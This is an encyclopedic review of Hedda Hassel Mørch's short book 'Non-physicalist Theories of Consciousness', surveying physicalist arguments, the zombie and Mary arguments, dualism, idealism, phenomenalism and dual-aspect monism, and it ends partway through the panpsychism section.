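# Hedda Hassel Mørch's "Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness"

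## The book, its reception, and the case for and against physicalism

*Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* (2023), by the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch of Inland Norway University, is a short introduction to one side of a long dispute in the philosophy of mind over whether conscious experience is purely physical. Physicalists think that a pain, or the sight of something red, is nothing over and above physical processes, most likely in the brain. Non-physicalists think that no physical account can capture what such experiences are like, but they disagree about what reality must contain instead.

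### The book and its reception

Cambridge University Press published the book online on 20 December 2023 and in print on 1 February 2024, in its series Elements in Philosophy of Mind. The paperback has 88 pages, and the online version is free to read. The series editor, Keith Frankish, is an unusual kind of physicalist. He is known for illusionism, which the publisher's page *About this Cambridge Elements Series* mentions. Illusionists hold that experiences have no phenomenal qualities and that people are under a systematic illusion that they do. Frankish therefore thinks that consciousness as Mørch describes it does not exist. In *Celebrating 2000 Elements*, he says he reads every manuscript in the series carefully and suggests ways to make it easier for readers.

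Mørch also has a stake in the debate, having defended a form of panpsychism in earlier papers. She gives nineteen pages to the family of theories it belongs to, fifteen to dualism, and seven to idealism and phenomenalism together. For the physicalist side, she refers readers to a companion Element, Pete Mandik's *Physicalist Theories of Consciousness*. That companion may never have appeared, since it is absent from the publisher's mid-2024 list of the series and from Mandik's publications on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers.

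Mørch sorts the theories by what each takes as fundamental (not made up of anything else) and by how each connects mind with matter. Dualists take both mind and matter as fundamental and hold that causal laws connect them. Subjective idealists take only minds and their experiences as fundamental, so they regard a tree as a collection of perceptions. Phenomenalists regard the tree as a lasting potential to produce perceptions, so it continues to exist when no one perceives it. Dual-aspect monists, whom most philosophers call Russellian monists after Bertrand Russell, believe in one kind of stuff, whose structure physics describes and whose inner nature is mental or, on a more cautious version, protomental (a non-physical precursor of the mental). Mørch discusses panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere, even in particles, mainly as the mental version of dual-aspect monism.

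No journal seems to have reviewed the book, which is common for a short textbook. The objections worth testing it against are mostly objections to the theories it presents rather than to the book itself. The Sorbonne keeps a copy on its online course platform, a small sign that the book is used in teaching.

Other surveys divide the field differently. Janet Levin's *The Metaphysics of Mind* (2022), an earlier Element in the same series, covers the five theories that she judges philosophers now take most seriously. These include dualism and Russellian monism but not idealism or phenomenalism. Robert Lawrence Kuhn's *A Landscape of Consciousness* (2024) is much broader, cataloguing theories in ten categories that run roughly from physicalist to non-physicalist. Kuhn gives separate categories to panpsychisms, monisms, dualisms, idealisms, quantum theories and integrated information theory, which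 is a neuroscientific theory.

Mørch would not count those last two as rival answers to the same question. A theory that links consciousness to quantum mechanics can be physicalist or dualist, depending on whether it makes consciousness fundamental. Kuhn's catalogue is more useful for looking up a theory, but Mørch's scheme shows more clearly what the theory commits its holder to. The boundaries between her categories are sometimes unclear. She concedes that phenomenalism might count as a kind of dualism, and she classifies one version of idealism as dual-aspect monism.

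### What physicalists claim

"Consciousness" can refer to abilities or to feelings. An animal is conscious in a functional sense if it takes in information about its surroundings, reasons, or keeps track of its own states. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. Thomas Nagel gave the usual definition in 1974, which is that a state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like for the creature to be in it. Pain makes an animal guard an injured leg, which is a function, but the animal also feels the pain. Someone can experience red in a dream with no red object nearby, while an apple goes on reflecting the same wavelengths of light when nobody is looking. Anyone can observe the apple, but other people have to infer a person's experience of it from what that person says and does.

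Mørch confines the dispute to phenomenal consciousness because mental functions give little reason to doubt physicalism. She cites David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of professional philosophers, in which 52 percent accepted or leaned towards physicalism and 32 percent accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism.

Physicalists hold that physical states constitute conscious ones, as bricks constitute a wall, but they disagree about which physical states these are. Identity theorists say they are specific kinds of brain activity. A stock example is that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, though Mørch warns that this firing seems to precede pain rather than accompany it. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. Pain, roughly, is whatever state alerts a creature to possible damage and makes it try to avoid that damage. C-fibres might do this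 in humans, some other organic process in insects, and a synthetic mechanism in robots. Functionalism therefore allows for conscious robots, provided they could replicate the relevant functions. Many functionalists think of the mind as software that could run on different hardware, whereas identity theorists think the hardware itself is what matters.

Both camps need an account of what "physical" means, which is surprisingly hard to give. Defining it as "made of matter" fails if matter must have mass and extension, because some particles have no mass and physicists can treat many as points. The natural alternative is to define the physical as whatever physics describes, but this leads to a dilemma that Carl Hempel raised in 1969. If "physics" means current physics, physicalism is false, because current physics is incomplete and its two main theories, quantum mechanics and relativity, contradict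 each other. If it means a completed physics, physicalism is empty, because nobody knows what that physics will contain, and even immortal souls would count as physical if it included them.

Mørch defines the physical by combining two fixes that other philosophers had proposed. The physical is what a completed physics could fully describe, provided that this physics is roughly continuous with today's and that nothing mental or protomental is fundamental in it. "Roughly continuous" is vague, since a strict seventeenth-century mechanist might have seen electromagnetic fields as a sharp break. But the definition depends mainly on the ban on fundamental mentality, which draws the line where the two sides of the debate draw it. The ban also means that physicalism could turn out to be false, because a future physics with consciousness among its basic ingredients would refute it. Some philosophers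 use "physical" more broadly, so that dual-aspect monism counts as physicalist, and for them the dispute is partly about terminology.

### Three arguments for physicalism

Non-physicalism was the usual view until the middle of the twentieth century, when, on Mørch's account, three arguments from science turned opinion.

The argument from mind–brain correlations starts from how closely experience depends on the brain. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, survived an iron rod through the head, but people who knew him said he changed from a balanced man to a coarse and profane one. Later evidence comes from tumours, surgery, anaesthetics, LSD and brain scans. This evidence supports supervenience, the thesis that consciousness never changes without some change in the brain. Physicalists say the best explanation is that the brain constitutes consciousness. This explanation avoids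 the fundamental laws that dualists have to add to tie each brain state to an experience.

This argument rests on simplicity alone, because dualism with suitable laws predicts the same brain scans and the same effects of brain injury. Mørch also observes that the argument's defenders tend to compare physicalism only with dualism, although subjective idealism and dual-aspect monism also posit only one basic kind of thing.

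The argument from physical causal closure concerns influence in the other direction, from mind to body. In Mørch's version it has three premises:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, meaning one that is enough by itself.
2. Conscious states have physical effects, such as behaviour.
3. These effects do not have more than one sufficient cause.
4. Therefore, conscious states are physical.

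Her example is a person whose arm lies in an awkward position. It hurts, and the person moves it. A physiologist would say that the position of the arm stimulates nerves, which send electrical signals to the brain. There neurons release chemicals that set off further neurons, until a signal travels back down and the muscles contract. The pain appears nowhere in this story. According to the first premise, which is the closure principle itself, the story has no missing link that something non-physical would need to fill. (Random quantum events do not break the principle, since it covers only events that have causes.)

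If the pain is non-physical, one of the three premises must be false. Interactionists reject the first, because they think the pain supplies a causal link that the neurons lack. Epiphenomenalists reject the second. They think the pain does nothing, so the person is wrong to think that the arm moved because it hurt. The third premise is false if the pain and the neurons are each enough to move the arm, but then two complete causes coincide every time anyone acts on a feeling. Physicalists can keep all three premises. If the firing of the neurons constitutes the pain, then the pain moves the arm because the neurons do.

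The second and third premises are supported mostly by how odd it would be to deny them, but the first needs evidence. Many philosophers have appealed to the conservation of energy, arguing that a non-physical influence would add energy to the physical world. But a non-physical mind might only return energy it had received earlier, and whether the evidence shows that specifically physical energy stays constant is open to dispute. Mørch, like David Papineau, puts more weight on physiology. Researchers have found no trace of non-physical influence in the brain and body, where it ought to show up. This supports a fairly good induction from the processes they have examined to those they have not, but it isn't proof. Nobody has followed an arm movement through every molecule, and Mørch says that signs of non-physical influence could still turn up.

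The third argument is based on the history of science. Astronomers once thought that the heavens consisted of a special kind of matter, physicians blamed disease on spirits, and biologists explained life by a vital force. Newton's physics, germ theory, and evolution together with the discovery of DNA replaced these explanations. Physicalists expect consciousness to be explained physically too, and they attribute the delay to the brain's complexity. The argument from physiology is similar, but physiologists' successes suggest that every bodily movement has a physical explanation, while the historical pattern is supposed to show that experience itself has one.

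### The epistemic gap

The arguments against physicalism all begin from an epistemic gap, meaning that facts about experience apparently can't be deduced from or explained by physical facts.

Nagel's example is the bat, which finds its way by echolocation and, if it is conscious, presumably has experiences quite unlike ours. However much zoologists learn about a bat's brain and sonar, it seems they cannot work out what it is like to be one. A physicalist can reply that this shows only that human brains are bad at imagining sonar. Frank Jackson's 1982 version avoids this reply by using an experience that most people can have. Mary, a brilliant scientist, has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned from books every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees a red rose, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she already knew all the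 physical facts, what she learns must be a non-physical fact.

Jackson later gave up the argument and became a physicalist. Mørch remarks that his change of mind has convinced far fewer people than the argument did. Going by the survey, though, the argument has not convinced most philosophers.

Chalmers's zombie argument is more ambitious, since it moves from what we can conceive to what could exist. A zombie is a being physically identical to a human but without conscious experience. Chalmers argues that zombies are conceivable, that if they are conceivable they are metaphysically possible, and that if they are possible physicalism is false.

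The last step follows from what constitution means. If a block of marble in a certain shape constitutes the statue of David, then no possible world has the block in that shape without the statue. Likewise, if brain states constitute experiences, no possible world has the brain states without the experiences. A single possible zombie would therefore refute physicalism. "Possible" here means free of any hidden contradiction. The laws of nature may well rule zombies out in the actual world, and Chalmers can agree that they do.

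The step from conceivable to possible is the hard one, because people often conceive of impossible things. Someone with a hazy idea of triangles can suppose that the angles of one in flat space add up to 170 degrees. This is impossible, and nobody who fully understands triangles can coherently suppose it. Mørch therefore holds that what we can conceive is a guide to what is possible only when we grasp the things in question by their real nature, and not by some superficial or incidental feature. She thinks that consciousness meets this condition, because its nature consists in what it is like and we have direct access to that. The condition ought to apply to the physical half of the zombie as well, and dual-aspect monists dispute whether physics gives us the real nature of matter.

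Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had an early form of the remaining argument. He imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as large as a mill and finding only parts that push one another, with nothing to explain a perception. Chalmers explains why in his modern version. Scientists explain a function by finding a mechanism that performs it, and a structure by finding its parts and how they fit together. That is enough for what he calls the easy problems, such as how the brain processes information or controls behaviour. The hard problem is why experience accompanies any of this. Even if neuroscientists establish that low serotonin goes with depression, they can still ask why it doesn't go with happiness, or with no feeling at all. Experience has functions and structure, but there seems to be more to it, which a method that explains only functions and structures will miss.

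If Chalmers is right, two of the arguments for physicalism are much weaker. Disease and life were problems about functions (making people ill, metabolism, reproduction), so explaining them physically gives no reason to expect a physical explanation of consciousness, which is a different kind of problem. And physicalists cannot claim that constitution is the simplest explanation of the correlations between brain states and experiences without showing how brain states constitute experiences, which Chalmers argues nobody can do.

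The main physicalist reply is that there is a gap in our knowledge but no matching gap in reality. Brian McLaughlin argues for this in a collection of essays on panpsychism, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Panpsychism* reports. On this view, Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. Similarly, a reader can know that Samuel Clemens was born in Missouri and be surprised to hear that Mark Twain was, although they are the same man. Non-physicalists answer that the two names mislead because each leaves out much about the man, whereas we grasp what pain is when we feel it. Much of the dispute depends on this point, because direct access might assure us that we have an experience without showing us everything that the experience is. If so, the Mary and zombie arguments prove much less than they seem to.

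Other physicalists reject earlier steps. Mandik, in a 2010 article listed on PhilPeople, defends an objection based on beings who know what it is like to see red without ever having seen it. Frankish, an illusionist, denies the starting point, that experiences have the phenomenal qualities physics supposedly leaves out. Illusionists have to explain why we are so sure that experiences have these qualities.

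Mørch doesn't discuss any of these replies in detail. She refers readers to a survey by Chalmers and suggests that physicalists are mostly moved by confidence in the case for physicalism, and are surer that the gap arguments contain a mistake than of where it lies. This is probably a fair description of many physicalists. But a newcomer who reads only this book will get the gap arguments almost in full and the replies only in outline. That is a bigger fault than Mørch could have foreseen, because the companion volume is missing.

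### Why closure becomes the chief test

Mørch discusses two further grounds for rejecting physicalism and considers both weaker. One is intentionality, the way thoughts are about things. Saul Kripke imagined an operation, "quaddition", that gives the same results as addition for numbers up to a limit, such as 57, and gives 5 for anything larger. Someone who has only ever added numbers below the limit has behaved just as if they were using quaddition, and Kripke argued that no physical fact determines which operation they mean by "plus". Some non-physicalists conclude that a non-physical fact must determine it.

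But intentionality, or aboutness, seems to be a relation between a mind and the world, and relations are the sort of thing that can be explained physically. Several philosophers have tried to explain it by creatures' ability to track objects around them. Others think that what it is like to have a thought determines what the thought is about, in which case explaining intentionality is part of explaining experience. Intentionality is a separate difficulty for physicalists only if it is itself fundamental, which few philosophers believe.

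The other ground is unity, the fact that colours, sounds and moods all occur together in a single point of view. Some dualists infer that these experiences belong to a simple subject distinct from all of them, and that a brain is too complex to be such a subject. A related argument starts from the claim that a person tomorrow either is or is not the same person as today, with no middle ground, while a body changes gradually. These arguments persuade only people who already believe in a subject over and above its experiences. Many non-physicalists instead agree with David Hume that the self is a bundle of perceptions, and explain unity by relations among the experiences.

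The gap arguments, if they work, undercut the appeals to correlation and to past success, but the closure argument is harder to set aside because they don't show which of its premises is false. A reader could accept everything Jackson and Chalmers say about Mary and zombies and still not know how a non-physical pain could move an arm. The gap arguments also give no reason to prefer one non-physicalist theory to another, since all of these theories make experience non-physical. The theories differ in how they explain the arm's movement. Interactionists say that the physical chain from nerve to muscle is incomplete, epiphenomenalists say that the pain moves nothing, and subjective idealists say that the chain is only a pattern in our perceptions. Dual-aspect monists leave the chain intact and say that physics describes it only from the outside.

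## Dualism, subjective idealism and phenomenalism

The closure argument applies directly to dualism. Dualists hold that causal laws connect mind and matter, so they have to say what a non-physical pain contributes to an arm movement that neurons already seem to explain. Mørch calls these laws psychophysical and treats them as additions to the laws of gravity and electromagnetism. One such law might be that a certain pattern of firing in the brain produces a certain pain.

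The physicalists' argument from simplicity is less of a problem for dualists. Dualists can grant that physicalism is simpler but reply that simplicity is a reason to prefer one theory over another only if both fit the data, and they count the epistemic gap as part of the data.

### Substance and property dualism

René Descartes held that mind and body are two substances, or fundamental kinds of thing. Property dualists think that a single thing can have two fundamental kinds of property. On their view, a brain has mass and electric charge, and also pains, which do not consist of properties like mass and charge. John Locke considered a similar idea in the seventeenth century, when he wondered whether matter could think.

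Property dualism is simpler than substance dualism, and it can explain why consciousness depends on the brain. If experiences can belong only to things that also have physical properties, there can be no experience without a body. Substance dualism includes the distinct, lasting subject that the arguments from unity support. Substance dualists can also accept at face value Descartes's claim that he could conceive of his mind existing without a body, and some welcome the possibility of an afterlife.

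Property dualists can account for most of this too. They can say that disembodied experience is possible in principle but ruled out by the actual laws of nature, and they can explain unity by relations among experiences. Some philosophers argue that property dualism implies substance dualism. The choice between the two views makes little difference to the closure argument, because dualists must explain how something non-physical could move the arm whether it is a property or a substance.

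### The interaction problem

Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia, who corresponded with Descartes, asked how an immaterial mind could move a body. Her objection does not depend on physiology, because it concerns how two such different things could affect each other at all.

Dualists usually reply with Hume's point that we see one event follow another but never perceive anything that binds the cause to its effect. If causation between physical things is unintelligible too, dualists need not make causation between mind and body intelligible.

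Mørch also offers a version of the problem for those who don't accept Hume's view. If causing something means transferring energy to it, a dualist could say that minds have energy just as bodies do. But physicists sometimes say that things *are* energy, and the equivalence of mass and energy gives this some support. If so, a cause transfers part of what it is made of. A mind that received energy from the brain would then acquire a physical part and no longer be wholly non-physical.

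Mørch allows dualists two replies. They can interpret the equivalence so that energy is still something things have, or they can deny that causation always involves a transfer. For example, a plant may die because a gardener didn't water it, even though no energy passes from the gardener to the plant. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* makes the related point that conservation laws count at best against dualists who think the mind can affect physical quantities such as energy.

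Mørch's argument also seems to require two substances. If pains are properties of the brain, there is no second substance for the energy to pass to. So her version is a problem for substance dualists, and only on a disputed reading of physics. The closure argument is a more serious problem, and dualists have three answers to it.

### Epiphenomenalism

Epiphenomenalists accept that the physical chain is complete and that the pain has no effects. Their psychophysical laws run only from brain to experience. They generally admit that this is unattractive, but they say the objections to their view give no reason to think it false. They hold it because they think the epistemic gap refutes physicalism and physiology makes interactionism very unlikely.

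The simplest objection to epiphenomenalism is that feelings plainly seem to cause actions. Epiphenomenalists say that this appearance is misleading. But if we can be wrong about that, perhaps we can also be wrong in thinking that we are conscious. Epiphenomenalists answer that we have direct access to our experiences but not to what they cause. This distinction is reasonable, since someone can be sure that their arm hurts and still be mistaken about what made it move.

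Jerry Fodor gave the best-known statement of the objection from agency, writing that if his wanting did not cause his reaching, nor his itching his scratching, then "it's the end of the world". He was reacting to a similar consequence of some kinds of physicalism, but the objection also applies to epiphenomenalism. Mørch argues that epiphenomenalism leaves us without any will over our bodies, let alone free will, like an audience watching a film of our own lives. A person could still bring about mental results, such as picturing a red circle, since closure concerns only physical effects. An epiphenomenalist could also treat intentions as physical, so that they cause actions while feelings have no physical effects, but then love could never lead anyone to intend a hug.

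As a last resort, epiphenomenalists can say that life may be less meaningful than we suppose. Umut Baysan defends epiphenomenalism more confidently in *Rejecting Epiphobia*. He responds to the objections from agency and self-knowledge, and criticises philosophers for treating a theory as absurd as soon as someone shows that it leads to epiphenomenalism.

Evolution raises a different difficulty. Natural selection favours useful features, and an experience with no effects is useless, but useless features can come along with useful ones, as the weight of a polar bear's coat comes with its warmth. William James asked the harder question of why feelings fit their circumstances so well. Burning hurts, for example, and eating is pleasant. If pain makes animals avoid whatever causes it, animals that enjoyed being burned would soon have died out. But if pain does nothing, an animal that enjoyed burns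 but still pulled away from fires would survive as well as any other, so natural selection could not explain why burning hurts.

The book's reply is that every theory has to assume some fit between feeling and behaviour:

- Interactionists need a law by which pain causes avoidance, although it might have caused pursuit. Given that law, selection explains why burns hurt.
- Epiphenomenalists need a law by which the brain states that cause avoidance also produce pain, although they might have produced pleasure. Given that law, selection explains why burns set off those brain states.
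- Physicalists need those same brain states to constitute pain and not pleasure.

Physicalists may say that constitution holds by necessity and so needs no explanation. Mørch disputes this, and notes that epiphenomenalists could concede it and still make the argument against interactionists.

Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett call this kind of fit psychophysical harmony, and it extends well beyond pain. The experience of red accompanies brain states that dispose people to say "I'm seeing red", but it could have accompanied states that made them talk about blue or start dancing. The intention to raise an arm accompanies brain states that raise arms, not legs. Mørch concludes that if each theory simply assumes a fit, epiphenomenalists are no worse off than anyone else.

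A footnote in her book weakens this conclusion. Mørch has argued elsewhere for the phenomenal powers view, a theory of causation on which, roughly, pain makes us avoid things because of how it feels. The link between pain and avoidance would then not be arbitrary. Epiphenomenalists can't accept this explanation, and she thinks physicalists would struggle to. If Mørch's explanation works, the evolutionary objection is not an equal problem for all sides.

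The objection from self-knowledge is that epiphenomenalism undermines itself. On a common view, a belief is justified only if the thing it is about helped cause it. If experiences cause nothing, then nobody's belief that they are seeing red is justified, and neither is the epiphenomenalist's belief about experiences in general. Chalmers replies that when we think about a present experience, the experience is part of the thought, so no causal link is needed. Mørch adds that other non-physicalists may need the same account to explain our direct access to our own minds. But Chalmers's reply covers only thoughts, so epiphenomenalists must still accept that people's brains would make them talk and write about consciousness in the same way even if they were not conscious.

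Mørch thinks epiphenomenalism conflicts with appearances, is inelegant because it makes experience depend on the physical world without affecting it, and deprives us of agency. She concludes that these problems don't decisively refute it, but that it is at a clear disadvantage if some rival avoids them without having equally serious problems of its own. That feelings appear to have effects is some evidence that they do, and elegance is a normal ground for choosing between theories, but the loss of agency is mainly a reason to hope that epiphenomenalism is false.

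### Overdetermination and interactionism

Overdetermination dualists hold that pain causes the arm to move, and that the firing of neurons is also sufficient to move it. Mørch compares this with a victim who is shot in the head and the heart at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed. With pain, though, the mental and physical causes would always have to coincide. The pain could never move the arm without the neurons firing, since that would violate physical causal closure.

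If movements are overdetermined, nothing explains why their physical and mental causes should match. One set of laws connects brain states to movements, another connects experiences to movements, and the two sets could differ in any number of ways. If the neurons would pull the arm to the left, the pain must also pull it left, at the same speed. This coincidence is additional to psychophysical harmony, and no rival theory needs it. Few philosophers therefore prefer overdetermination to epiphenomenalism, even though epiphenomenalism has serious problems.

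Interactionists deny that the neurons alone are enough to move the arm. The pain might move it on its own, or the pain and the neurons might do it together, as a drought and a lightning strike can start a forest fire that neither would have started alone. Some interactionists suggest that consciousness might influence quantum events whose outcomes the physical laws seem to leave undecided. Others appeal to strong emergence, the idea that complex physical systems behave in ways that the laws of microphysics cannot account for, even in principle. The laws of chemistry, biology or neurology might then be fundamental too. When such behaviour appears in a brain, an interactionist can say that consciousness causes it.

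Physicalists reply that there is no clear evidence of strong emergence. Even if scientists found some, the new laws could be biological or neurological, and so physical in a broad sense. The discovery would then refute the claim that microphysics explains everything, but it would not show that a mind was at work. Mørch adds that most believers in strong emergence think it also occurs in molecules and cells, including those of plants and bacteria. Interactionists must therefore either attribute consciousness to all of these, which brings them close to panpsychism, or explain why emergent behaviour has a mental cause in brains and a physical cause everywhere else.

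Mørch concludes that interactionism depends largely on future science. Of the three dualist answers, it is the only one on which the pain makes a difference to what happens, but it is also the one that brain research could most directly count against.

### Subjective idealism

Subjective idealists reject the assumption, shared by dualists and physicalists, that the physical world exists independently of experience and that we must explain how experience fits into it. The eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley, who gave subjective idealism its classic form, argued that belief in an independent physical world is unsupported and, on reflection, makes no sense. He did not offer his idealism as a solution to the problem of consciousness.

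Berkeley argued that belief in a physical world independent of minds is unsupported, because we perceive only our own ideas, by which he meant mental states of every kind. We might perceive a tree by way of an idea if the idea resembled the tree, but Berkeley thought that mental and physical things are too different in nature to resemble each other. He also argued that the belief makes no sense. If we try to conceive of a tree that nobody perceives, he said, we end up imagining how it would look or feel, which brings in a perceiver. He concluded that a tree is a collection of perceptions.

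Mørch doesn't criticise these arguments, but the one about conceiving looks weak. Someone who pictures a tree on an empty island may have to imagine how it looks from somewhere. It doesn't follow that they are imagining a spectator too.

Mørch concentrates on the order in our perceptions. Someone who looks at a tree, closes their eyes and opens them will see the tree again. We would ordinarily say that the tree was there all along and caused both perceptions. Berkeley said that God caused them, and that the tree continues to exist because God always perceives it.

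Subjective idealists can easily answer the closure argument. If physical things are collections of perceptions, then physiologists who trace a signal from nerve to muscle have found a regular sequence of perceptions, and there is no independent physical chain to exclude the pain as a cause. The correlations between mind and brain are a little harder to explain, because an experience of red is not a perception of the visual cortex. Subjective idealists can say that the patient's experience of red correlates with the perceptions of a surgeon or scientist who observes the patient's brain. Both are mental, so subjective idealists, like physicalists, believe in only one basic kind of thing.

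Without a mind-independent physical world, subjective idealists and phenomenalists have trouble explaining the regularities in our perceptions. If they leave the regularities unexplained, they must treat the order of the whole perceived world as a coincidence. If they appeal to God, they add a complicated hypothesis that needs its own support, and Mørch remarks that even believers may doubt that God would arrange creation this way. They could instead posit fundamental laws that connect perceptions directly. But physics has only about seventeen kinds of fundamental particle, while there are countless kinds of human experience, and laws that dealt with each kind separately would be vastly more complicated than those of physics.

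Helen Yetter-Chappell has the most developed answer to this problem. In *The View from Everywhere* (2025), she agrees with Berkeley that something outside us must sustain objects and keep our perceptions regular, but denies that it has to be a god in any recognisable sense. She proposes a vast unity of experiences that combines how everything appears from every possible point of view and need not have beliefs or intentions. It changes according to laws like those that materialists believe in. When someone sees a tree, part of this unity becomes part of their mind.

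This answers much of Mørch's objection. The laws no longer have to coordinate different people's perceptions, because people perceive the same tree by sharing parts of one larger whole. But much of the complexity has moved from the laws into the whole, which must contain the look of every leaf from every angle, correctly joined to its feel and its neighbours. Yetter-Chappell also gives up Berkeley's easy answer to closure. If the larger whole follows laws like those of physics, and a person's pain is not part of the nerves and muscles in it, we can ask again whether the pain affects where the arm goes.

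Yetter-Chappell's idealism is hardly subjective idealism by Mørch's definitions, since trees no longer depend on human or animal observers. Her main case for it has little to do with explaining consciousness. *Idealism and the Best of All (Subjectively Indistinguishable) Possible Worlds* emphasises that an idealist world would be just as it appears and could literally enter our minds when we perceive it. *Helen interviewed on Idealism* (a 2021 blog post) reports that she gave the theory about 30 percent credence while she was writing the book.

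### Phenomenalism

Like Berkeley, John Stuart Mill understood objects in terms of perceptions, but he included possible perceptions as well as actual ones. He defined matter as a "permanent possibility of sensation". On this view, an apple is a standing potential to produce experiences of redness, sweetness and so on, so it doesn't need God to keep it in existence when nobody is perceiving it.

Mørch thinks that phenomenalism also explains why our perceptions are regular, because the potentials are stable. Jonathan Riley, a Mill scholar, disagrees. In *Michael Pelczar, Phenomenalism*, a review of the main modern defence, Riley (2023) argues that phenomenalists observe the regularities without claiming to know why they occur. If he is right about Mill, phenomenalism solves only one of the two problems Mørch thinks it solves.

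Michael Pelczar develops Mill's theory at book length in *Phenomenalism* (2022). He had already set out its core in *Defending Phenomenalism* (2019), where he argued in its favour that only phenomenalists can believe in one basic kind of thing and still accept that a world physically identical to ours could contain no experience. In such a world, all the potentials for experience would exist, but none would be realised. Not every potential for experience is a physical thing, however. The potential to dream of a gold brick isn't a gold brick, because the dream doesn't cohere with the other experiences that people have or could have.

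Critics can use the method of the zombie argument against Pelczar by imagining a world in which people have exactly our experiences but there are no trees, only brains in vats connected to a computer. Pelczar answers that this world differs from ours in its potentials, since someone there could see the vats. But if a world of disembodied minds had all the same experiences and potentials as ours, he says, it would contain trees, and its inhabitants would merely have an unusual explanation of them.

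Another objection to phenomenalism is that a potential needs something to underlie it, as the arrangement of a glass's atoms underlies its fragility. Pelczar replies with the example of radioactive decay. A radon atom has about a 50 percent chance of decaying within four days, and as far as anyone knows, nothing more basic explains this. He also imagines a world where the chance is 90 percent but, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, only half the atoms decay in that time. The same events could happen in both worlds even though the potentials differ, so actual events do not determine the potentials. Mørch accepts that the idea of potentials with nothing underlying them is respectable, since several philosophers who are not phenomenalists think all fundamental physical properties are of this kind.

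She is more worried that phenomenalists put human perceivers at the centre of nature, whereas physicists describe things that mostly affect one another, many of them invisible. Pelczar replies that potentials for experience can give rise to other potentials. On his view, this is what happens when the Mississippi deposits silt and builds a delta, whether or not anyone is watching. He admits that a full theory would have to show how to translate unobservable things such as particles into these terms, which he does not attempt in the article.

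Mørch objects that this reply makes phenomenalism hard to tell apart from dualism. If the potentials mostly affect one another and only occasionally produce an experience, they look like ordinary physical objects with a few mental effects. Riley has a similar suspicion for the opposite reason, since he wants to keep Mill's theory simple. He thinks Pelczar's version contains a subtle form of realism in which the physical world causes the regularities in our experience. Richard Fumerton's *Phenomenalism or the Causal Theory of Objects* (2025) considers whether a causal theory of objects would be more plausible.

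Pelczar denies that he is a dualist. He points out that materialists distinguish radioactive decay from the potential for it, and nobody calls them dualists for that. This is a fair answer to the charge as Mørch states it. Pelczar's electron is by definition a potential for experience, however many other potentials it affects along the way, so unlike a dualist's electron, it could not exist in a world where experience was impossible.

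The answer doesn't help with closure, though, and Pelczar largely concedes this. If the potentials that make up the brain already account for the arm's movement, the pain has no further role in causing it. He says that phenomenalists, like dualists, are under some pressure to deny that experiences cause behaviour, and that they can use whatever defences dualists have. In 2019 he claimed that phenomenalists have one advantage over dualists, because on their view experience remains relevant to the physical world by realising the potentials that make up that world. But a pain could be relevant in this way without helping to move the arm, and Mørch reports that Pelczar has since told her he no longer considers this a real advantage.

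## Dual-aspect monism, including panpsychism

Dual-aspect monists want to say that pain helps move the arm without adding anything to the physical chain of causes. They think this is possible because even a complete physical description of the chain leaves out what the things in it are like in themselves.

### What physics leaves out

Mørch explains the idea with mass and charge. An electron's charge is its tendency to repel things with the same charge and attract things with the opposite one. Its mass is its resistance to acceleration and its gravitational pull. Both are ways of behaving towards other things, and we can't learn from either what the electron is apart from this behaviour. Descartes thought the essence of matter was extension, or taking up space, but Leibniz pointed out that taking up space is just keeping other things out of it.

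Physicists also state their basic theories in mathematics, which arguably describes only relations. All we know about the number 2, for example, is that it is larger than 1, half of 4, and so on. Dual-aspect monists conclude that physics describes only structure, meaning the relations between things, and that these things must also have intrinsic properties, which they have independently of anything else.

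Mørch compares physical structure to software. A program is a set of logical relations, and it can't exist concretely unless some hardware runs it. A virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) can run a program, but it must ultimately run on hardware too. The analogy reverses the functionalist picture of the mind as software, since physics describes the software and experience, or something like it, is the hardware.

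The full argument runs as follows:

1. Physical properties are all structural.
2. Structural properties need something with intrinsic properties to realise them.
3. Phenomenal or protophenomenal properties are intrinsic.
4. They are the only intrinsic properties we know.
5. We should not posit unknown properties when known ones could do the job.
6. Therefore, phenomenal or protophenomenal properties realise physical structure.

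The third premise is plausible for experience, since what red looks like seems to involve more than its causes and effects. Mørch supports the fourth by arguing that other candidates are relational. Shape reduces to spatial relations, for example, and an apple's colour to a disposition to produce colour experiences. But this premise suits panpsychists better than panprotopsychists, because nobody is directly acquainted with anything protophenomenal.

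The second and fifth premises are the most open to doubt. Structural realists, discussed below, deny that structure needs anything to realise it. Mørch defends the fifth by comparison with dark matter, which physicists posited only because nothing familiar would do. But part of the dispute is whether experience could realise structure in an electron, and positing an unfamiliar property there may be no more extravagant than positing experience somewhere so unlikely. Some philosophers, including Rae Langton and David Lewis, think we can never know the intrinsic properties of matter.

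### Solving two problems at once

This argument doesn't depend on any difficulty in explaining consciousness. Most recent interest in the view comes from the hope that it avoids both the epistemic gap that troubles physicalists and the closure argument that troubles dualists. Dual-aspect monists avoid the first as dualists do, by making experience non-physical. To avoid the second, they distinguish two versions of the closure principle:

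- On the narrow version, every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient cause with only physical properties.
- On the broad version, every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient cause whose *structural* properties are all physical.

Dual-aspect monists reject the narrow version because they think a purely physical cause would be structure with nothing to realise it, like a program without a computer, and so could not exist, let alone move an arm. They accept the broad version, which they say is all the evidence supports. Physiologists have found that the causal relations they examine fall under physical laws, but they cannot infer from this what the neurons are like intrinsically. If the pain is part of what the firing is like intrinsically, the pain and the firing are not competing causes.

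Interactionists cannot use this reply, because their psychophysical laws would add causal relations that physics does not contain. The reply also depends on the second premise above, because if physical structure could exist by itself, the pain would again have no causal role.

Galen Strawson offers another argument for panpsychism. Our consciousness seems to emerge from particles in the brain. If these particles had no experience at all, he says, nothing about them could explain why combining them produces consciousness. He calls this brute emergence and thinks it is impossible, so he concludes that particles must already have experience. Thomas Nagel considered a weaker version of the argument, in which particles need only be protoconscious. He rejected its conclusion as too implausible, although he couldn't say where the argument went wrong.

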